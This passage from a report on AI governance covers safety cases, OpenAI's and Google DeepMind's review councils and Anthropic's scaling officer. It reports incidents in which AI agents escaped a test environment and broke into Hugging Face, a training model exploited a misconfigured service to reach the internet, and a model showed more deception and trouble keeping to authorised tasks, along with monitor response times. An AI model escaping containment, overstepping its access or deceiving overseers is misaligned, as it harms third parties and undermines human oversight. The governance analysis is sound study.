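Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", make them short and easy to understand, and have them written mainly by the people who operate the system. The ministry also set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Shorter documents would help, since directors rarely read thousands of pages, but an independent body that can ground an aircraft probably matters more than renaming the documents.

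### A safety case for the release example

According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A very short safety case for the release in 14 days with ordinary safeguards might look like this, with an invented limit in the main claim.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Customers use the model through the company's own service, with ordinary safeguards, and cannot download it | Release plan and list of safeguards |
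| Main claim | The chance that the release causes a $100 billion disaster is below 1 in 10,000 | The three arguments below |
| First argument | The model is below the capability threshold | Evaluators' tests, which leave a 30% chance that it is above |
| Second argument | A model below the threshold could not give an attacker decisive help | Outside experts' report on how the company set the threshold |
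| Third argument | Customers cannot take the model over the threshold with extra tools or better prompts | Tests with such tools, and a margin for a year's improvement |

The first argument is the weakest link. If a model above the threshold has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, as in the earlier calculation, the evidence supports a risk of

0.3 × 0.01 = 0.3%,

which is 30 times the limit. The company can repair the case in two ways. The six-week test could bring the chance of being over the threshold below 1%. Or the company could add the stronger safeguards and show that they cut the chance of disaster for a dangerous model from 1% to about 0.03%. Arguing more eloquently from the existing tests would not help.

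The product team writes the case, using the evaluators' results, and the head of product signs it. Reviewers who had no part in building the model then look for flaws in the case. They need the authority to reject it, so they could be the technical authority described earlier or a regulator. Their signed decision goes to the board with the case.

The 30% estimate becomes hard to overlook, because the team has to fill in the evidence column beside the first argument. The team could still describe the tests as "reassuring" and leave out the number, so reviewers should see the original results. Management decides whether to ask for permission, and the reviewers can stop the release by withholding it. Afterwards the head of product answers for what the case claimed, and the reviewers answer for accepting it. If the team had started the case when training began, it would also have learned months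 earlier that it needed a six-week test.

### The 2024 proposals and the safety engineers' reply

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, before Piper Alpha, and their use later spread to railways, defence and self-driving cars. Interest in using them for frontier AI grew rapidly in 2024, with proposals by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme that year. In *Safety Cases*, the institute's researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they also list open questions about method.

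Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from the frameworks that AI companies already publish. A framework covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers one. A safety case must also justify the framework itself, so it has to explain why models below the company's threshold are safe as well as show that this model is below it. The simplest argument, used in the table above, is that the model cannot do serious harm even if it tries. For more capable models, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

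Safety engineers welcomed the attention, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) complains that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI versions address only whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, but AI developers often argue only that they tested the model and found nothing bad.

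Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on test results, with no explanation of why they are sufficient. Another proposal suggests that arguments about an organisation's culture suit only less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more plausible, because more depends on the people running a system when it is less well understood.

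Their criticism is strongest on timing. A developer that waits until release can no longer cheaply remove dangerous material from the training data, and by then it has already spent the development money and announced a release date. They are a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some industries write the safety case before development and update it throughout. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because a model's developers cannot explain why each part is there, as an engine's designers can.

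### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting the idea, starting with training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company gathered more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. Waiting for this evidence before proceeding follows the reasoning of a safety case, although OpenAI did not have a written one.

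In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the abilities that emerge in each new model make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. At the time, it was still writing the framework to formalise the practice.

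The fullest outside account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines is 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also reports. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

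Acceptance can lapse. The company is supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Offshore operators also had to revise their cases when a platform changed, but these triggers matter more for AI because a model changes during the activity that its case covers.

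The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use inside the company or release to customers, as The Indian Express points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It says the company has introduced safety cases, but OpenAI does not say that each review requires a full one. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a board committee oversees them.

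The three vetoes are a real change from OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which that advisory group could only make recommendations for the company's leaders to accept or reject. But the head of research and the chief scientist also want the run to succeed, and all three reviewers are senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not confined to one level of management. He calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

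Outsiders have seen the rules for these cases but little of their content. Under the guidelines, internal overseers and auditors have access to the cases, and the public is to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed case for any run. It has said the work of its four outside assessors complements its safety cases, and Apollo Research's part is close to a review of one. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will examine, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. If Apollo states plainly in its reports which claims failed, the public may learn more from them than it would from the cases.

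### Authors who look for support

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Partly for this reason, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on a developer's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The Nimrod is a good example of what worries him. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence of risk throughout development, and that engineers already call a document that merely confirms what its authors believed "paper safety". They are right about what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is concerned with what busy people will do in practice, and the engineers' own experience supports his concern.

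OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible remedy, but its value depends largely on who writes it. A colleague who will work on the same run next month has little to gain from stopping it. An independent challenge team would do better if its members came from outside the project, had their own computing budget and sent their report to the decision-makers unedited. The company could also occasionally plant a serious error in a safety case to test whether the team catches it.

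### How safe is safe enough

There is no agreed level of risk at which reviewers should accept an AI safety case. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If we apply that limit to the $100 billion disaster in the release example, the company would have to be 99.999% sure that the model was below the threshold, and no existing test could establish that. Under the earlier comparison of costs, release was the better choice as long as the overall risk of the disaster stayed below 0.2%, which is 20,000 times higher. Because limits can differ this much, a company that may choose its own can make almost any model pass.

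British law partly addresses this by requiring operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the release example, a 0.5% chance of disaster from a dangerous model made the expected benefit of waiting $150 million, against a cost of $200 million. An ordinary comparison favours release, but the British test favours waiting because a cost one-third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. People can still argue about what "gross" means, but the rule requires the company to give other people's safety more weight than its own revenue. A regulator or the board would have to impose the rule for it to bind an AI company.

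### Weak evidence about new abilities

Evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as the comparison with the Navy's rules on evidence showed. Safety cases make this problem worse in one respect, because a long argument is only as good as all its parts together. If the main claim needs five supporting claims, and reviewers are 95% sure of each, then the chance that all five hold is

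0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

if they are independent. Each step looks solid on the page, and the conclusion has nearly a one in four chance of lacking support.

Supporters can fairly answer that this uncertainty exists even when nobody writes it down. An executive who approves a release after a reassuring meeting is relying on the same five claims. Developers can also add evidence that does not depend on testers finding everything, such as records showing that they kept dangerous material out of the training data, and they can limit what they claim. Buhl and colleagues' sample case, for example, allows for a year's expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and requires a new case once that margin is used up.

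For some models, no one will be able to complete an honest safety case. The regime is meant to withhold permission in these cases, but a company with a competitor close behind may disagree and look for more lenient reviewers.

### Reviewers who know less than the author

A developer writing a safety case has seen every test, including those it leaves out. Suppose the case relies on 40 tests, two of which have serious flaws. Reviewers who repeat five at random have a 24% chance of including at least one of the flawed tests. Repeating 20 raises that to 76% but costs far more. Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on the weakest part of the case, but they need experts to find it, and developers employ most of those experts.

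Assessors also need to hear from staff who have doubts. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that such employees are the ones who point out blind spots. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but that helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for.

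The offshore regime never removed this disadvantage, but it gave HSE six months for review, inspectors who could visit the platform, and the right to reject an argument it did not understand. That right needs no extra resources and is probably the most useful of the three to an AI reviewer. A reviewer who refuses by default can send back an answer they don't understand, and the delay then falls on the person who can explain it.

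### Inside the Three Lines model, or in place of the second line

A safety case fits fairly easily into the Three Lines model. The first line writes it, the second line reviews it, internal auditors check that the reviewers do their job, and the board decides how much risk a case may accept. The European Code's division between executives who own risks and executives who monitor them would also work. The company needs to change only one rule, to block any launch that lacks an accepted case. If the chief risk officer reviews the case but the chief executive can overrule a refusal, the company has better paperwork, but the chief executive still decides whether to launch.

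A company could go further and drop much of its second line. Risk staff spend a lot of their time finding out what the first line is doing, writing policies for it and arguing with it. When the product team has to find the hazards and defend its own controls, a small group of expert reviewers can take over most of that work. A regulator or the shared technical body suggested earlier could employ these reviewers, which would make them more independent than any second line.

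Some second-line work would remain. Each safety case covers one activity, so somebody still has to notice when several acceptable releases add up to an unacceptable risk, or when a team has described its project in a way that avoids needing a case. Somebody also has to handle compliance with privacy and employment law, which does not need a safety case. A young AI company with few risk specialists might reasonably keep a small compliance staff for these jobs and put its best technical people on the review team.

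## Internal councils that advise executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both ask councils of senior staff to review their most dangerous models. At OpenAI, the council advises the chief executive, who decides. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release. Google DeepMind's councils can approve or reject safety plans themselves, but company executives lead the councils.

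### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework*, last published in full in April 2025, sets out who makes decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, and refers readers to the older document for details on decision-making.

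Evaluators first test a model for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes a known route to severe harm much easier, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what it can do. They treat the score as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

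The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence that the safeguards work, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

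The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. Executives can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives and can review their decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. Employees have a smaller role. They can report a suspected breach of the rules and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This could be valuable because an evaluator can object if the summary calls the tests reassuring and they know otherwise.

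One clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change and make sure that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it must remain more protective than the competitor. Executives losing customers to that competitor would want to hear that these conditions are met, which would severely test the advisers' independence.

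### The committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's leaders (Carrier Management, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. By February 2025, OpenAI described the committee as overseeing major releases, with the authority to delay one until safety concerns were resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

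OpenAI made that authority a commitment to the state when it reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the terms on which the state allowed the reorganisation. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, published similar terms. The committee stayed with the Foundation. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, it can require extra safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit it.

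The company's directors must also base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission, not on shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions it counts in the two states' agreements.

The committee has much more power than an internal auditor, who can only report. But the Preparedness Framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so OpenAI can put a model on sale unless the committee learns of a problem and acts. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, a submarine stays in port until all three offices agree.

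The committee is only partly independent of the company's board. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the company board's meetings as an observer. When OpenAI signed the memorandum, the committee's other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both boards. Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board (Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The second such director appears to be Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Because the rule applies to the Foundation's directors rather than the committee's members, OpenAI could comply even if the chair were the only committee member not on the company's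 board.

Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals. But she says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The Foundation itself owns 26% of the company, so in the release example it would bear about $52 million of the $200 million cost of waiting.

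The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, which should make executives take the committee seriously. It also has a right of access to the company's employees, so committee members could question evaluators directly instead of relying on an executive's summary. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to KPBS (2025). A year later, outsiders have very little information to judge whether he was right.

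### What OpenAI rewrote in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks listed in the older document. It also covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. Lawyers run the process for updating the framework and present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for the purposes of European law.

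It also records that OpenAI, "out of an abundance of caution", has treated a model as having reached a new threshold when the company could not rule this out. Under this practice, a product team cannot argue that uncertain test results are too weak to trigger stronger safeguards.

In July, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that, at the end of the month, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) notes that it is undisputed that the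 work is divided among senior staff, and argues that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

Putting research and safety under one executive may make it easier for safety staff to get computing power and early access to models. But it weakens the separation that the European Code recommends between monitoring risk and developing models. OpenAI could satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but it names nobody for the role in its published framework.

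On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. In September it published its guidelines for training, covered in the previous section, which let any of three senior leaders veto a training run on the basis of its safety case. In November it published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete new Preparedness Framework, and on 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the chief executive as the final decision-maker on releases.

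### Who acted in 2026

Five events tested this structure. The public record usually shows what the company did, but rarely which person or committee decided it.

| Event | Known to have acted | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI restricted the use of its frontier models in research systems | Whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test, and when the board committee learned of the attack |
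| Training pause, August | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold | Who ordered the pause and who approved the restart |
| Training pause, September | A monitoring system raised the alarm and a staff member responded; OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days | Who ordered the longer stop and who ended it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI withheld the model, and its head of safety explained why | What the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and whether the board committee took part |
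| Lawsuit, 16 November | The State of California sued OpenAI | What the directors knew about the safeguards before the attack |

In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

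This exposed a problem with the order of OpenAI's steps. The Safety Advisory Group normally begins its review when evaluators send it a Capabilities Report, but here the danger came from an evaluation. The Preparedness Framework lets the company review a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, but Pachocki explained that the forecast had been wrong. A second, independent forecast might have led the company to monitor the model, although a second team could have made the same mistake.

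OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, a different model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company disclosed on 18 August that it had also paused two weeks of training on models intended for release.

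The older framework is blunter about Critical models, calling for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and some training and evaluation continued under the new security requirements. The company may have regarded those requirements as the missing standard. That reading would be defensible, but a board would want independent advice on such a judgement, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who made it.

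OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later and includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI published this safety assessment 27 days after the first warning. An internal council can work at that speed because its members already have access to the model and know the tests. It is harder to judge from outside whether 27 days was enough.

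On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company has built a "control room" that can stop a model's output in research systems within 35 seconds of an order.

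No council could meet in 18 minutes, so the staff on duty need the authority to stop a run. OpenAI's August rules, as Help Net Security describes them, expect its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is an improvement on July. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI designed the monitors after it knew what that attack looked like.

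Restarting a run deserves more scrutiny than stopping one, because a mistaken restart could repeat the incident, while a mistaken pause wastes time and money. By the time a restart is considered, the people in charge of the project are also behind schedule and may feel pressure to resume. The Safety Advisory Group would be a natural body to advise on restarts, and the company could tell the board committee before each one.

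OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal process can stop a valuable product. It does not show which part of the process worked, and no published account credits the committee with halting the release. The advisers may have objected and the executives agreed, or the executives may have needed no persuading after the summer's incidents. The committee's power may also have influenced the executives even if nobody used it.

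California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim yet. The case could reveal more about OpenAI's structure than any of the company's publications, because the state can ask for internal documents, including any warnings to executives or directors. Nine months before the attack, the state had secured the committee's power to halt releases, but that power would have been of little use because the agents were not on sale and the danger arose during a test.

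### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, has two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. In April 2025 its co-chairs were chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and head of responsibility Helen King. The AGI Safety Council, then led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of AI that is as capable as people at most cognitive tasks and recommends safeguards.

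The company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching one. If the model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan. Under the February 2025 version, a governance body, such as one of the two councils or Google's Trust and Compliance Council, then reviews and approves the plan.

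If a model reaches a critical capability level at which people could misuse it, the developers add safeguards and write a safety case. Google makes the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body judges the case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

This gives the councils a firmer role than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since a release needs their approval as well as their advice. However, the phrase "appropriate governance body" lets Google choose who reviews each case. Google could send a difficult case to the council most likely to accept it, and outsiders would not know. When Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, it said it had a response plan involving more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards,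 but did not name the body that had approved the plan.

The councils are also part of management. Their executives work closely with the research leaders, so their approval is less independent than that of the Navy's technical authority. DeepMind's founders once wanted more independence from Google. They spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would keep DeepMind's most powerful AI out of a single company's control, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

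Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, has an internal audit department that reports to the Audit and Compliance Committee of its board. This department is a third line of defense, and OpenAI has not described anything similar. The auditors could check whether the councils received complete test results and whether product teams implemented the safeguards they had promised, but there is no public evidence that they do.

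Alphabet's board has no committee comparable to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes, so such a proposal has little chance without their support. The directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, so they may spend less time on any one model than OpenAI's directors would.

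Alphabet's size could make its executives more willing to wait. The $200 million cost of the delay in the release example would be less than 0.1% of its 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. The same delay would hurt a company much more if it depended on its next model for most of its income. But the head of an AI division is judged on the division's results, and may feel competitive pressure as strongly as the head of a smaller company.

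### How the councils fit the three lines

| Role | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Research and product leaders, under the chief executive | Research leaders and Google's product teams |
| Second line | Head of safety, Safety Advisory Group, legal and compliance staff | The two safety councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council |
| Third line | No internal audit unit named in the published frameworks | Alphabet's internal audit department, with no public sign that it audits model safety |
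| Board | The company's board, with the Foundation's committee able to halt releases | Alphabet's board |
| Final decision on a dangerous model | Chief executive or delegate | The governance body that judges the safety case, for general release |

Both companies partly merge the first and second lines. OpenAI's advisers may help build the safeguards that they later assess, and the reorganisation reported in July put one executive in charge of both research and safety. At Google DeepMind, an executive who helps run the laboratory can also chair the body that reviews its work. The Three Lines model allows this as long as internal audit is separate, because auditors can then tell the board if the overlap is causing problems.

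OpenAI appears to have no internal unit that reports on model safety to the board's Safety and Security Committee without going through management. No published document describes one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions ongoing legal and compliance reviews and independent audits of security controls, but lawyers and compliance officers are part of management, and security auditors do not examine how executives decide on a release. The committee is independent of management and can demand information, but its members are part-time directors who rely on others to prepare it, and the Safety Advisory Group reports to the executives.

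A stock market listing may partly change this. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up, but Nasdaq has no such requirement. OpenAI would still have to decide whether its auditors should review model releases as well as accounts. Its outside assessors, including METR, cannot fill the gap as long as none of them is assigned to review release decisions.

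### What advice from insiders is worth

The case for an internal council is strong. Its members already understand the tests, while a committee of outside directors would need days to learn what they know. Members can see unreleased models without creating a new security risk, and they can suggest a partial solution, such as releasing a model to a few trusted customers first. OpenAI's group can also fast-track urgent cases.

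The difficulty is that favourable advice carries less information when the advisers have something to lose by objecting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is too dangerous to release, and that a council approves 95% of acceptable models. If it also approves 10% of the dangerous ones, the chance that an approved model is dangerous is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%.

If worry about their jobs leads the members to approve 60% of the dangerous models, it is

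(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 21%.

The chief executive hears "yes" from either kind of council and may not know which kind gave the answer. Independence alone would not solve the problem, because outside directors who do not understand the tests might also approve 60% of the dangerous models. A company needs reviewers who can recognise a bad test and are free to say so.

OpenAI's one-year terms discourage advisers from objecting. An adviser who blocks a popular launch in spring may not be on the group next year, and executives never have to explain why. Defenders can point out that OpenAI documents the group's reasoning and that a chief executive who ignored a written warning would look very bad after an accident. The lawsuit makes that threat more credible. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that executives sometimes put safety concerns ahead of a launch. But a written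 record restrains executives only if advisers are willing to put their warnings in writing.

Giving the Safety Advisory Group a veto would not be enough, because executives who knew the group could stop them would have more reason to appoint agreeable members. OpenAI could let the Safety and Security Committee appoint the chair and some of the members for terms of about three years, and require the committee's consent to remove them. It could also send every recommendation to the committee at the same time as to the chief executive. This second change would take almost no effort and would let directors object before a release, so it would suit a company that wanted to keep the chief executive in charge.

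In the release example, OpenAI's evaluators would put the 30% estimate in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group could review it well within the 14 days. If OpenAI followed its practice of assuming the worst when it cannot rule out a threshold, the group would recommend the stronger safeguards without waiting for the six-week test. The chief executive could still reject the recommendation and accept the risk. The Safety and Security Committee could then halt the release if somebody told it in time. At Google DeepMind, a council would review the response plan, and the release might also need an approved safety case, depending on how Google treated a 30% chance of being over the threshold. Afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive would answer to the company's board, whose members the Foundation can replace, and Google DeepMind's leaders would answer to Alphabet's management. Neither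 company's published rules set a personal penalty for a careless decision.

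## A responsible officer and a trust that appoints directors at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's main safety policy, decide whether to release a dangerous model, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive decides unless the directors step in. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no shares in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic kept both arrangements when it went public on 19 November 2026, but it also gave its founders a share carrying slightly more than half the votes on most other matters.

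### Who approves a release

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth in less than three years.

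Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly released model, and any model used only internally whose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research are significantly greater than earlier reports described. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send the report to the board and the trust only after approving it, and they must include the internal criticism.

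The officer also approves decisions to develop or release particular models. This resembles a technical authority's sign-off, but the officer's position is much less secure. The policy gives the officer no fixed term or protection against dismissal, and it has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and ensures that the work has enough resources. In SUBSAFE, by contrast, the people who set the standard do not also check compliance with it.

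Anthropic has chosen founders for the post. Sam McCandlish held it while he was chief technology officer, and in October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would succeed him. Someone that senior understands the models and is hard to ignore. But a head of research who approves releases is partly judging his own work. Under the European Code, the executive who monitors risk would have no role in research.

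The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to an already high risk, because competitors' models would create much the same danger anyway. Requiring their approval is a good safeguard, since the argument is a tempting excuse. But the chief executive and the officer approve the report first, so they have a lot of influence over whether the argument appears in it. They can avoid the extra votes by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, which is the conclusion that most needs checking.

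### Reports from staff and reviews by outsiders

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the officer and an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and give the board a quarterly summary of reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a process for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Boeing's experience suggests that employees will use these channels only if they trust them, and the rules alone cannot show whether Anthropic's employees do.

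Staff can challenge a Risk Report only if they can read it. Until July, everyone with regular security clearance was supposed to receive the unredacted version. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company's stated reasons are that it is growing and that some of the information is very sensitive. The concern is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people who could notice an omission.

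About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. The firm does not judge whether the decisions were right. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning if the trust asks for one. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if both the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves and the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high standard, for instance by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

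The review would probably come too late to affect a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and are asked to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the directors saw it. Anthropic says it wants reviewers to finish before the board and the trust look at the report, and may require this later. METR's permanent access to the company, described earlier, could partly make up for the delay.

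### How the trust chooses directors

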